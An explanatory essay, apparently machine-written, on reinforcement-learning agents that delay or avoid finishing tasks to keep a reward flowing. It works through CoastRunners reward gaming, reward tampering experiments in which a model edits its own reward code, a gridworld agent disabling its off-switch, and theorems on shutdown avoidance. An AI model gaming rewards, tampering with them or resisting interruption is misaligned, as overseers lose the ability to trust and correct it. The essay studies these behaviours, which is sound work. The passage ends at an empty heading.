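# When agents keep a source of reward alive instead of finishing the task

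## Tasks that stop paying when they are done

Some tasks provide rewards only while the work continues. A repairer who charges by the hour stops earning money when the repair is done, and some video games give points along the way but none for finishing. Someone who wants the most reward from such a task may do best to leave it unfinished. This problem matters in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, because designers often reward signs of progress instead of the finished job. Much of the theory comes from older work in economics, where the owner of a mine or a fishery faces a similar choice between drawing on a source and using it up.

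The standard example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in a short OpenAI post, *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI was training programs to play video games and had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games. Most people who play it take the aim to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. However, players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and progress round the course earns nothing directly. The team assumed that the score would still reflect finishing the race.

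Instead, the program found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared some time after each hit. It drove in a large circle there, timed to hit the targets just as they came back. The boat kept catching fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players.

That figure is relative to human players, most of whom were presumably trying to win the race, so it does not by itself show that circling earns more than finishing. Clark and Amodei also state that circling earned more than anyone could earn by completing the course in the normal way. They do not say how much more, and they do not mention a bonus for crossing the finish line.

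### A worker with a button

The vocabulary of reinforcement learning is easiest to learn from a smaller example. A worker has a job to do and a button marked "done". At every step, she either keeps working, which pays one coin, or presses the button, which pays five coins and ends the job.

The worker is the *agent*, the thing that chooses. The *state* is the situation at a given step (job open or job closed), her two options are *actions*, and the coins are *rewards*. A *policy* is a rule that determines what she does in each state. The open job is a *reward source*, a state or stock that keeps producing reward for as long as the agent leaves it in place, and the five coins are the *completion reward*.

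The *return* is the sum of her rewards from start to finish. If she carries on for three steps and then presses, she collects 1 + 1 + 1 + 5 = 8 coins, compared with 5 for pressing at once. Usually, later rewards count for less. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, waiting three steps before pressing is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 × 5, or about 6.4, which is still more than 5. With γ = 0.5, it is worth about 2.4, so she should press at once.

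Murphy's (2024) book-length survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the return finite when the interaction could go on forever, and it generally encourages an agent to reach its goal sooner. At γ = 0.99, for example, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. But the agent in that example gets all its reward at the end, whereas the worker earns reward before she finishes, and at γ = 0.9 discounting is too weak to make her finish sooner. Murphy also interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction will end at the next step. An agent with γ = 0.99 then behaves as though it had about a hundred steps left.

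One run from start to finish is an *episode*, and the state that ends it is a *terminal state*. Murphy defines a terminal state as one that leads only back to itself, with a reward of zero each time. A new episode may begin afterwards, but its rewards do not count towards the return of the old one. So when the worker presses "done", she gives up every later coin, even if somebody hands her an identical job a minute afterwards.

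*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) says that in classic reinforcement learning, an episode usually ends when the agent reaches the goal, fails, or reaches a fixed limit on steps. A language model in training ends its own episode by producing a marker that closes the response, so the episode's length depends on the model's policy.

### Three conditions

A task gives an agent the opportunity to gain by not finishing when three things hold:

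1. Some state pays the agent for as long as it lasts.
2. Completing the task ends that state, and the pay with it.
3. The agent can postpone completion.

The worker's job has all of these features. If she had no wage and could earn only the five coins, she would gain nothing by delaying. If her wage continued after she pressed the button, like a pension, she would have no reason to put off pressing it. If the job ended at the tenth step whatever she did, she would have no choice to make.

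These conditions make *prolongation* possible, which means delaying or avoiding completion in a way that keeps a source of reward active. Whether prolongation earns more than finishing depends on the reward per step, the completion reward and the discount factor, as the worker's sums at 0.9 and 0.5 suggest.

### The boat and its imitation

CoastRunners meets all three conditions. The boat can keep scoring for as long as it stays in the lagoon, finishing the race ends the scoring, and nothing pushes the boat to cross the finish line. The boat prolonged the race by *farming*, which means repeating a rewarded cycle of actions that does not advance the task.

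DeepMind (2020), the AI laboratory now part of Google, attributed the behavior to shaping rewards, which are small rewards that a designer adds along the way to make a task easier to learn. In DeepMind's account, the shaping reward for hitting targets changed the best policy from racing to circling. This is slightly imprecise, since according to OpenAI the targets were the game's own scoring system and not an addition to it, but in either case the reward for hitting targets made circling the best policy.

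*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a well-known imitation of the race, built on a small grid as one of a set of safety tests. The agent gets a reward of 3 whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, and it can collect just as much by stepping back and forth on one arrow as by going round the track. Unlike the original, this race has no finish line. An episode runs for 100 steps, and an agent that completes a lap starts the next one with the same rewards available. The second condition therefore fails, because the agent can farm reward but has no ending to put off. Researchers have used this gridworld often since, but their results are evidence only about farming, which is just part of what happened in the lagoon.

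### The repairer

A repairer who charges by the hour also meets the conditions, at least when he has no other work waiting. He earns money until he hands back the machine, and a customer who can't judge how long the repair should take can't hurry him. He can prolong the job without repeating a rewarded cycle, by working slowly or replacing parts that would have lasted. Prolongation can therefore occur without farming, and the reverse is also true.

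If another customer is already waiting with a machine to repair at the same hourly rate, though, the repairer loses nothing by finishing, because his pay continues without a gap. The second condition must therefore concern the agent's total reward, not just the reward from one job. An agent in an episodic task is always like the repairer with no customers waiting, because the return for one episode doesn't include any reward from the next.

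A repairer can also write down hours he never worked. This is a different kind of dishonesty, because he falsifies the record used to bill the customer instead of prolonging the job.

### Tampering with the reward

The false invoice has a counterpart in reinforcement learning called reward tampering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines it as inappropriate influence by the agent on the process that produces its reward. The agent might alter the program that computes the reward or corrupt the information that program receives. The paper expressly excludes the "gaming" of a reward function that stays intact. The boat's behavior was gaming in this sense, because it hit real targets and the game counted them correctly. *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), from the AI company Anthropic, compares tampering to an employee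 who hacks the payroll system to add a zero to his salary. Anthropic treats the circling boat and the hacked payroll as milder and graver forms of specification gaming. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) distinguishes farming from tampering by where the agent acts. Farming exploits a cycle in the world, such as dropping a key and picking it up again for another reward, whereas tampering acts on the agent's own reward channel.

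Tampering on its own does not satisfy the three conditions. Suppose the worker tampers with the coin counter. If she sets it to record ten coins for every step of work, she has more reason to keep the job open, so she is both tampering and prolonging. If she sets it to record a million coins for pressing "done", the tampering is just as serious, but she presses it immediately instead of prolonging the job. Anthropic's experiment was closer to the second case. The model could edit a copy of its own code to earn a higher reward for completing tasks, and it did so in 45 of 32,768 trials.

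One of the gridworlds built by Leike and colleagues is a borderline case. An agent waters tomatoes, each of which has a 3 percent chance of drying out at every step, and earns a reward for each tomato that looks watered. If the agent steps onto a bucket tile, it puts the bucket over its head and every tomato looks watered. It then keeps earning the reward for as long as it stays there, which meets the first condition. But keeping tomatoes watered is a task with no end, so the agent has no completion to postpone.

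### Resisting the off switch

In the usual example of an agent that prevents people from switching it off, the agent is trying to finish its task, though it may look as if it were prolonging it. Leike and colleagues put the agent in a warehouse where the way to the goal leads through a narrow corridor. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, and loses 1 for every step. On one tile of the corridor, it has a 50 percent chance of being interrupted. An interruption holds it there until the episode ends at step 100, and it still loses 1 per step. The agent can disable the interruption by pressing a button elsewhere, but this makes the walk longer.

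If we invent distances of ten steps for the direct route and five more for the detour to the button, an agent that takes the direct route gets 40 half the time and −100 the other half, an average of −30. An agent that takes the detour gets 35 every time. An agent that maximises reward will therefore disable the switch, although the designers wanted one that neither seeks nor avoids interruption.

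The warehouse task does not meet the first condition, because no state in it gives reward while it lasts. The agent loses a point at every step, and its only positive reward is the 50 points for finishing. Finishing does end the episode, and the agent could delay it, but delaying would lower its total reward. The agent avoids being interrupted before it finishes the task, whereas the boat avoided finishing.

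The motives can occur together, since an agent with a rich reward source also loses reward if somebody switches it off. One way to tell them apart is to offer the agent a button that completes the task immediately. An optimal agent would press it at once in the warehouse but leave it alone in the lagoon.

### Optimal agents and trained agents

That last test is about *optimal* agents. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. It follows from the states, actions, rewards and discount factor, and one can often work it out by hand. A learning algorithm gradually adjusts a trained agent's policy using the episodes the agent has gone through, and it isn't guaranteed to reach an optimal policy.

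The worker could easily miss it. Suppose that early in her training she presses "done" on the first step nearly every time. She collects her five coins, hardly ever sees a second wage, and the algorithm strengthens the habit of pressing. At γ = 0.9, never pressing would give her a return of 10, twice as much, but she has almost no experience from which to learn that. The trained agent therefore finishes the task even though prolonging it would earn more.

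Agents can also fail to learn a task when finishing it is the best policy. Metoyer calculated that finishing the task beat every policy that abandoned it on all 200 layouts sampled from a small maze game. Yet agents with an action that reset their own reward signal learned the task in only 2 of 80 training runs, against 71 of 80 without that action. When two policies earn equal reward, as looping and lapping do in the gridworld boat race, the course of training determines which one the agent learns. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained language models of four sizes on that race, and all of them ended up stepping back and forth on one arrow because training never sampled the laps.

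Clark and Amodei showed that their trained agent in CoastRunners learned to circle, and that circling outscored a normal finish. DeepMind, retelling the result, described circling as the optimal policy. That may well be right, but the result doesn't establish it, because some other route through the game could score higher still.

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that training does not generally produce an agent that values its reward signal. In his account, "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent": a reward for picking up trash strengthens whatever inside the program led it to notice and pick up trash, and the program need not aim at reward at all. On that view, "the agent maximises reward" describes the optimum and is only a guess about the trained program. A boat that valued its score would leave the lagoon as soon as it could tell that the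 targets no longer counted, while one with an ingrained habit of hitting targets would presumably go on circling.

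## When continuing pays more than finishing

The simplest reward source gives the same amount at every step for as long as it lasts, like the wage of the worker with the "done" button. Her wage is r per step, and pressing the button pays a completion reward R but no wage for that step. With r = 1 and R = 5, she did better to carry on at γ = 0.9 and to press at γ = 0.5. Both results follow from one inequality, which also gives the value of γ at which the better choice changes.

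### One more step

If she finishes now, she gets R. If she works one more step and then finishes, she gets r now and R a step later, which is worth r + γR today. Waiting is better when

r + γR > R, or equivalently r > (1 − γ)R.

The right-hand side is the value she loses by waiting one more step, since each step of delay reduces R by a fraction 1 − γ. She gains by waiting when the wage exceeds that loss.

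At the next step, the job, the wage and the completion reward are all the same, and the coins she already has don't affect the choice. "One more step, then finish" therefore beats finishing immediately at every step, so she never finishes.

When the source of reward is constant, comparing neighbouring steps is enough to find the best time to finish. If waiting one step is no better than finishing now, waiting ten steps isn't either. Never finishing is worth W = r + γr + γ²r + … = r/(1 − γ), and working n steps and then finishing is worth W + γⁿ(R − W). If W > R, the second term is a loss that shrinks as n grows, so every further step of delay helps and never finishing is best. If W < R, the second term is a gain that shrinks as n grows, so the agent should finish at once. If W = R, the timing makes no difference. The condition W > R is equivalent to r > (1 − γ)R, the condition for one step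 of delay to help.

With r = 1 and R = 10, the three plans are worth:

| γ | Finish now | One more step, then finish | Never finish | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 9 | 5 | Finish now |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | All tie |
| 0.99 | 10 | 10.9 | 100 | Never finish |

At γ = 0.99, a completion reward ten times the wage is far too small, because it would have to exceed 100 times the wage to make finishing the better policy. The best policy switches abruptly at γ = 1 − r/R, which is 0.9 when the completion reward is ten times the wage. A designer who raises γ from 0.89 to 0.91 to make an agent plan further ahead therefore changes the best policy from finishing on the first step to never finishing.

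Without discounting, the size of the finishing reward R doesn't matter, because any positive reward per step eventually adds up to more than R. *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that if every reward outside the terminal states is positive, the policy with the highest undiscounted total reward avoids terminal states.

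### A chance of losing the job

Now suppose that each time the worker carries on, there is a chance h that the customer cancels the job before her next step. She then loses both the wage and the completion reward. Pressing now still gives her R for certain, but waiting is worth only r + γ(1 − h)R, so she should wait when

r > (1 − γ(1 − h))R.

This is the earlier inequality with γ(1 − h) in place of γ. At γ = 0.99, with r = 1 and R = 10, a hazard of 5 percent lowers the value of never finishing from 100 to about 17, still more than the 10 from finishing. A hazard of 10 percent lowers it to about 9.2, so she should finish at once. The two choices are worth the same at a hazard of 1 in 11, or about 9.1 percent.

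Murphy's reading of 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends relies on the same equivalence. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that an outside observer can stop, such as a self-driving car with an uneasy passenger. A stopped agent moves to a state with no reward. When the observer's likelihood of stepping in doesn't depend on the agent's behavior, the problem reduces to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a constant discount factor.

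The hazard has this effect only if it ends the wage and the completion reward together. If it ends only the wage, the worker can still collect R afterwards, so waiting one step is worth r + γR as before and h doesn't affect the comparison. She works until the wage stops and then finishes. If the customer may withdraw only the completion reward, the condition for waiting is again r > (1 − γ)R. When that condition holds, the worker's best plan is never to finish, so the threat of losing a reward she wasn't going to collect would not hurry her.

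A hazard that rises with delay can lead the agent to finish eventually, even if the wage stays the same. In the model of Tennenholtz and colleagues, the chance of a stop grows as the agent accumulates behavior the observer dislikes. If the customer's chance of cancelling is 1 percent after the worker's first step, 2 percent after her second and so on, then at γ = 0.99 she should work for nine steps and finish on the tenth, when the coming risk exceeds 9.1 percent.

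### A known last step

A fixed limit also ends the delay. Suppose there is no discounting or hazard, and the job closes after T steps whatever the worker does. If she knows T, she waits until the last step, because each step of waiting earns her r and R will be worth just as much later. On the last step she has to choose between one more wage and the completion reward, and she presses the button if R is larger than r.

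With T = 100, r = 1 and R = 10, she collects 99 wages and the completion reward, 109 coins in all. Pressing at once would have given her 10, and never pressing would have given her 100.

This is delay, whereas the worker with γ = 0.99 and no limit abandons the job. The two workers look identical for the first 99 steps. The difference matters a great deal to the customer, who gets a late repair from one and nothing from the other. But it changes the delaying worker's own return only slightly. If she miscounts and doesn't finish the repair on the last step, she gets 100 coins instead of 109.

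The button finishes the job in one step, but real tasks often take longer to finish, and her delay could then easily turn into abandonment. If finishing took fifteen unpaid steps, she would give up 15 coins in wages to earn 10, so she would do better to let the job expire. To delay safely, she also has to know T. If the job might close at any moment without warning, the limit acts as a hazard, and the earlier inequality applies.

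### Growth against discounting

The worker's inequality is a special case of a rule about when to collect a reward. Someone who can collect it now or later should wait while the reward's growth rate exceeds the discount rate, and collect it when the two rates become equal. In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) find this rule in evolutionary biology, economics and machine learning.

The value today of a reward collected later is its size at that time multiplied by a discount. In percentage terms, this value changes at the reward's growth rate minus the discount rate, so it rises while the growth rate is above the discount rate and peaks when the two are equal. For example, a reward that starts from nothing and gains the same amount every year is growing at a rate of 1/τ per year after τ years. With a discount rate of 5 percent, the best time to collect it is after 20 years, when 1/τ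 has fallen to 5 percent.

To apply the rule to a constant source, we have to include the worker's wage in the growth rate. Her completion reward stays at 10 coins, so without the wage the growth rate is zero and the rule implies pressing the button at any discount rate above zero, which is wrong at γ = 0.99. When she declines the 10 coins, she immediately receives 1 coin, so she gives up a net 9 coins by waiting. One step later she can press the button and receive 10. Her 9 coins have grown to 10, a continuous growth rate of ln(10/9), or about 0.105 per step.

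The discount rate δ is −ln γ, which is 0.223 at γ = 0.8, 0.105 at γ = 0.9 and 0.010 at γ = 0.99. Comparing these with the worker's growth rate of 0.105 gives the same three answers as the table. Tannira and Bettencourt make a similar calculation for a gambler who tries an unfamiliar slot machine. The gambler gives up an amount Δ once and gains information worth D on every later step, which they treat as growth at a rate of ln(1 + D/Δ). For the worker, Δ is 9 and D is 1, which gives the rate of 0.105.

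She never finishes because her growth and discount rates are both constant, so they never cross and there is no best time to stop. For the delay to be finite, one of the rates has to change. Hazards add to the discount rate, so the customer who gradually loses patience raises that rate until it exceeds the growth rate. A source that yields less as it runs down lowers the growth rate, while one that grows back can keep it up.

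The rule reverses for losses, so discounting can discourage finishing. By this arithmetic, a person whose debt grows more slowly than the discount rate does best to put off paying it forever, which Tannira and Bettencourt call "seemingly 'rational' but ruinous". Yin and colleagues give a reinforcement learning example with two ordinary states and a terminal one. The agent loses 1 when it moves from the first state to the second, gains γ when it moves back, and loses 1 if it finishes from the second state. At γ = 0.99, each round trip loses 0.01 before discounting, so an agent that circles forever accumulates an unlimited loss. Yet its discounted return, measured from the second state, is exactly 0, which is better than the −1 for finishing. Circling remains the best discounted policy however close γ is to 1, as long as it is below 1. Designers who rely on discounting to make an agent finish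 sooner are assuming that the agent gains from finishing.

### Avoiding the end under most reward functions

The conclusions so far depend on the particular values of r, R and γ. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) argues much more generally that patient optimal agents tend to avoid terminal states under most rewards they might be given. The argument has five premises.

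1. The agent follows an optimal policy in a world with finitely many states, each of which has its own reward.
2. A terminal state leads only to itself, whatever the agent does. Designers often represent shutdown in this way.
3. The agent is perfectly patient. It maximises its average reward over an endless future, so only the states where it ends up matter and not what it collects on the way.
4. The agent could also settle permanently in other states.
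5. "Most" refers to a count. Take any set of reward values, list every way of assigning them to the states, and count the assignments that favour each outcome.

Suppose an agent can settle in one of three places, shutdown, a left room or a right room, and the rewards for them are 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of the six possible assignments, and one of the rooms gets it in the other four, so the agent has reason to avoid shutdown in four cases out of six. With 999 rooms and all rewards different, it would have reason to avoid shutdown in 999 cases out of 1,000. Because the agent can't leave a terminal state such as shutdown, it must avoid entering one to settle anywhere else.

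Turner and colleagues illustrate the result with the video game Pac-Man. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a single "game over" state, whereas a living player can still reach and settle into thousands of other places or patterns of movement. Most possible reward functions for the game therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like its real score.

The third premise assumes more than it may appear to. The proof about terminal states covers average reward, which corresponds to γ = 1, so it doesn't establish what an agent with γ = 0.99 will do in an arbitrary environment. For discount factors below 1, Turner and colleagues prove a narrower theorem, which requires one branch of the world to contain a copy of everything available in the other. Their suggestion that agents with γ close to 1 would accumulate resources at others' expense is a conjecture.

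### How the rewards are counted

The model also differs from the worker's case in that a terminal state gives its own reward at every step forever, whereas her button pays once. If "job closed" paid 10 coins per step forever and "job open" paid 1, she would press the button immediately at any discount factor. With a single payment of 10 coins and γ = 0.99, she never presses it. The worker avoids the end because her pay would stop, while an agent in the model avoids it because the alternatives outnumber it. The theorem therefore gives a separate reason for avoiding an end and does not show that agents prolong tasks.

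The count no longer applies under the usual convention, in which a terminal state gives zero reward, because that fixed reward can't be reshuffled with the others. The signs of the other rewards then matter most. With γ = 1, positive rewards everywhere else keep the agent going, while negative ones lead it to the terminal state, as with the warehouse agent that lost a point per step. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, come closer to the worker's case. They count the reward for shutdown once, because the agent can visit it only once, but count a state's reward repeatedly if the agent can keep returning to that state. With a high enough discount factor, the repeated reward is worth more than the one for shutdown.

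In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) criticises the method of counting states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains more options than the rest of the world, and the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. One could reply that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much alike, but this would mean giving up the method of counting states, on which the original conclusion depended.

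This seems to me a strong objection to reading "most reward functions" as "most agents".

It doesn't undermine the worker's inequality, which doesn't depend on the number of states. If a thousand connected "job closed" states replaced the single one and none of them gave any reward, she would still wait whenever r > (1 − γ)R.

Thorstad also objects that people don't draw rewards at random. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates more bad arrangements but doesn't make any of them more likely. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this point. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one without bad incentives.

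Agents can be more prone to prolong a task when designers choose the rewards than when the rewards are random. A designer who rewards every sign of progress gives the agent positive rewards throughout the task, which favours staying in it. The targets in CoastRunners were chosen deliberately and worked this way.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea. He uses symmetry between outcomes to express ignorance about an agent's goals, and concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. However, he thinks the claim may be of little use for prediction, because it's often impossible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. He also faults the existing theorems for assuming that agents maximise a discounted sum of rewards. This assumption limits what the theorems can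 establish about agents in general, but a task like the worker's has this objective by construction.

### From optimal policies to trained agents

The worker's inequality and the theorem both describe optimal policies, and a trained agent's policy may not be optimal. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

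The later paper *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the assumption of optimality with *retargetability*, which means that changing some setting, such as the reward function, can redirect a decision procedure towards different outcomes. It shows that retargetability is enough to produce the same tendencies, and that some procedures well short of optimal have it, including some that learn from experience. The result still concerns most settings of the procedure, so it leaves open Thorstad's question about which settings designers would actually choose.

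Krakovna and Kramar consider only settings that fit an agent's training. If the agent never encountered shutdown in training, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep revisiting changes none of the rewards it received. We therefore can't tell from the training record which version the agent has learned. Under their assumptions, the agent is still likely to have an incentive to avoid shutdown when it first faces that choice. This reasoning doesn't apply to a worker who has pressed the button many times in training, because she has already experienced the reward for finishing.

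*The Veto Variable* (2026) defends the theorems but leaves open whether today's most advanced AI systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable. It also cites Turner's own later argument, that trained policies do not optimise reward, as a reason for caution about these results.

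## Sources that run out

Many reward sources run down as the agent draws on them, unlike the worker's wage, which stayed the same however long she kept the job open. The economist Harold Hotelling developed the standard model of such a source in "The Economics of Exhaustible Resources" (1931), which analyzes how fast a mine owner should sell the ore.

### The owner of a mine

Ore in the ground neither grows nor decays, so an owner who leaves it there gains only if its net price rises. The net price is the market price minus the cost of digging the ore out. Suppose the net price is $100 a tonne and money earns 5 percent interest. An owner who sells a tonne today will have $105 in a year. She should sell now if she expects next year's net price to be below $105, and wait if she expects it to be higher.

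The comparison is the same for every tonne, so if one tonne is worth selling today, so is the whole mine. But as Tannira and Bettencourt point out, prices would collapse if every owner sold everything at once. As today's price falls, waiting becomes more attractive, until the expected rise in the net price matches the interest rate. This result is Hotelling's rule. As Livernois (2009) states it in *On the Empirical Significance of the Hotelling Rule*, the net price of a nonrenewable resource must rise at the rate of interest when a competitive market is in equilibrium.

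Real mineral prices have often failed to follow the rule, partly because reserves are uncertain and new technology changes extraction costs. But a single owner's choice between selling and waiting doesn't depend on whether the whole market follows the rule.

### A chest of coins

Suppose the worker's job gives her a chest of 100 coins instead of a wage, and she can take as many as she likes at each step. Pressing "done" still ends the job and pays a completion reward, which is now 20 coins. Each coin gives the same reward whenever she takes it, so its "net price" grows at zero percent, less than any positive discount rate. She should therefore empty the chest on the first step and press the button on the second. Taking a whole source at once is called *liquidation*.

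At γ = 0.95, liquidating the stock and then finishing is worth 119 coins, while taking ten coins a step for ten steps and then finishing is worth only about 92. A finite stock therefore gives her no reason to delay. Without discounting, both plans are worth 120 coins, so she has no reason to prefer either one.

A limit on how fast she can take the coins would give her a reason to stay. If the chest releases at most 10 coins per step, the ten-step plan becomes the best one, because each step brings in 10 coins and delaying the completion reward costs her only 1. Many reinforcement learning tasks have such a limit because the environment gives a set amount of reward per step.

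She would also spread out her withdrawals if taking many coins at once brought diminishing returns. Suppose taking x coins in one step gives a reward of √x. Emptying the chest immediately is then worth 10. If we ignore the completion reward and allow fractions of a coin, her best plan at γ = 0.95 is to take 9.75 percent of the remaining coins at every step, which is worth about 32. Tannira and Bettencourt derive the general result that an agent should take everything at the single best moment when reward is proportional to the amount taken, and spread the taking over time when returns diminish.

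Under the best plan, the reward from the last bit of coin taken at each step rises at the discount rate. This is Hotelling's rule again, but without a market. When mine owners as a group sell a lot of ore, the price falls, which has the same effect as diminishing returns.

Costs that rise with speed also slow her down. If taking x coins in one step costs x²/40 coins' worth of effort, emptying the 100-coin chest in one step costs 250 coins. Taking ten at a time costs 2.5 coins per step and leaves her a profit of 7.5 coins per step.

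### When each payment is smaller than the last

A source may also pay an amount that shrinks on a fixed schedule. Suppose the job pays 10 coins for the first step and 20 percent less for each step after that, so 8 for the second and 6.4 for the third. The completion reward R is 20 and γ is 0.95.

As with a constant wage, the worker should carry on while the next payment is greater than (1 − γ)R, which here is 1 coin. The eleventh payment is 1.07 coins and the twelfth is 0.86, so she should take eleven payments and then finish.

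She can stop at the first payment that is too small because all the later ones will be smaller still. In general, taking the payment yₙ after n earlier payments changes the return by γⁿ(yₙ − (1 − γ)R). This change is positive at first and negative from the twelfth payment onwards, so the return has a single peak:

| Payments taken before finishing | Return |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20.00 |
| 5 | 46.58 |
| 10 | 50.96 |
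| 11 | 51.01 |
| 12 | 50.93 |
| 20 | 48.66 |
| Never finishes | 41.67 |

Her return changes little near its peak. Taking twenty payments instead of eleven nearly doubles the wait for the finished job but lowers her return by less than 5 percent. An agent that learns from its returns therefore gets only a weak signal about exactly when to stop, though the timing may matter a great deal to the customer.

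The discount factor also has a more gradual effect than it did with a constant wage, where a small increase in γ could change the best policy from finishing at once to never finishing. Here, raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 increases the best number of payments from eleven to eighteen. Doubling the completion reward at γ = 0.95 reduces the best number from eleven to eight.

At γ = 1, waiting doesn't reduce the completion reward, so one more payment is always worth taking. She can get as close to 70 coins as she likes by finishing late enough, but she gets only 50 if she never finishes. There is no best time to finish unless something else, such as a step limit, sets one.

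The stopping rule is also correct only if payments stay below the threshold once they fall below it. If the next two payments are 0.5 and 10 coins, under the rule the agent would finish now, because 0.5 is below the threshold of 1. Finishing now is worth 20 coins, but taking both payments and then finishing is worth about 28.

### When another job is waiting

So far, the worker has had nothing else to do after finishing. If another job is waiting, finishing gives her the completion reward and brings the next job closer. Let F be the value of all future jobs, discounted back to the moment she finishes this one. She should stay only while the next payment is greater than (1 − γ)(R + F). Better or closer jobs increase F, which raises the threshold and shortens her stay.

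Suppose there is an endless queue of identical jobs, each with the same shrinking payments and completion reward, and some unpaid steps of travel between them. At γ = 0.95, her best plan is:

| Unpaid steps before the next job | Payments taken before finishing |
|---|---|
| No next job | 11 |
| 19 | 7 |
| 9 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 |

With no gap at all, she presses the button at every step and collects 20 coins each time.

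The biologist Eric Charnov published the best-known version of this rule in 1976, for an animal feeding in patches that run down as it eats. According to his *marginal value theorem*, a forager gets the most food per unit of time by leaving a patch when its rate of gain there falls to the average rate over the whole habitat, including travel. If a patch yields g(T) in time T and travel takes time t, the long-run average is g(T)/(T + t). Staying a moment longer raises this average only if the patch is currently yielding food faster than the average.

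The worker's threshold approaches Charnov's as γ approaches 1, because (1 − γ)R approaches 0 and (1 − γ)F approaches her average pay per step. With a nine-step gap, for instance, five payments and the completion reward total 53.6 coins over 15 steps, or 3.57 per step. The fifth payment, 4.10 coins, is above that average and the sixth, 3.28, is below it, so leaving after five follows Charnov's rule.

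The same average applies to every patch. In *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) go through the derivation for a habitat with several types of patch and find that the forager should leave each type at the same rate of gain. It should therefore leave poor patches sooner than rich ones that decline in the same way.

Stephens (1988) lists the assumptions in *Foraging Theory Up, Down, and Sideways*. A patch's total yield must rise at first and eventually level off. The forager must also know the habitat in advance, recognise each type of patch on arrival and ignore anything it learns while feeding. Real animals and trained agents rarely meet the conditions on the forager.

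If pressing "done" ends a reinforcement learning agent's episode, F is zero. The agent's best policy is then to collect all eleven rewards, even when people have plenty of other work for it.

### Agents that learn to forage

In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) trained twelve agents in a simulated three-dimensional world with two patches that gave reward. A patch's reward fell by about 1 percent for every step an agent spent inside it, and entering one patch restored the other. Each patch darkened as its reward fell, so the agents could see how much was left. They received no reward while travelling between patches.

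The agents learned to leave a patch before it was empty, after about 122 steps on average, and to spend about 58 unrewarded steps travelling to the other one. They stayed roughly 10 steps longer for each extra metre between the patches, as the theorem predicts, but left on average 15.8 steps later than the optimal time given by the theorem.

Discounting explained most of this. The theorem has no discounting, but these agents gave less weight to later rewards, and the reward for leaving came only after the journey. Wispinski and colleagues used each agent's own discount factor to simulate the choice between leaving and staying one more step. Compared with this benchmark, the agents stayed only 0.9 steps too long on average, which was not distinguishable from zero. Their behavior was therefore close to the best policy for the objective they had been given, though that policy does not collect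 the most reward per step.

Discounting encourages an agent to stay in a patch that has no completion reward, because travel delays the reward for leaving. The worker does have a completion reward, so discounting encourages her to finish sooner.

The figure of 15.8 steps probably understates how far the agents were from the undiscounted optimum, because Wispinski and colleagues calculated the recommended leaving time from each agent's own average reward. An agent that overstays or takes a roundabout route lowers its average, which makes the recommended leaving time later, so its stay looks less excessive.

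Fonseca and colleagues compared three learning algorithms on a similar task in a two-dimensional world, with patches 3, 5, 7 or 9 squares apart. By their formula, an agent should stay in a patch for about 24 steps at the shortest distance and 40 at the longest. At the shortest, it should leave while the patch is still yielding nearly four-fifths of its initial reward.

DreamerV2, which learns a model of its world and plans by predicting what will happen, stayed close to the recommended times but tended to stay slightly too long at three of the four distances. PPO, a widely used algorithm that learns without such a model, stayed much too long at all four, and its average stay was longest in the layout where the recommended stay was shortest. The third algorithm, R2D2, showed no sign of learning the task.

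Fonseca and colleagues attribute DreamerV2's success to its world model. That may be right for their task, but they didn't tune any of the algorithms. A world model also can't be necessary in general, because the agents trained by Wispinski and colleagues came close to the best policy without one, once discounting was taken into account. PPO's long stays are therefore better evidence of incomplete learning than of an agent that has learned that staying earns more reward.

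*Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (Bai, Shuai and colleagues, 2025) reports a small preliminary experiment on whether agents could anticipate a change in the source of reward. Two patches three squares apart on a track took turns offering a reward, switching every ten steps. The best plan was to give up the last, small rewards at one patch to reach the other just as its reward peaked. A standard agent did not learn this pattern. An agent trained to give more weight to future losses did better but left a few steps too early. When it also received the time as an input, it matched the best plan almost exactly.

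### Do people and animals stay too long?

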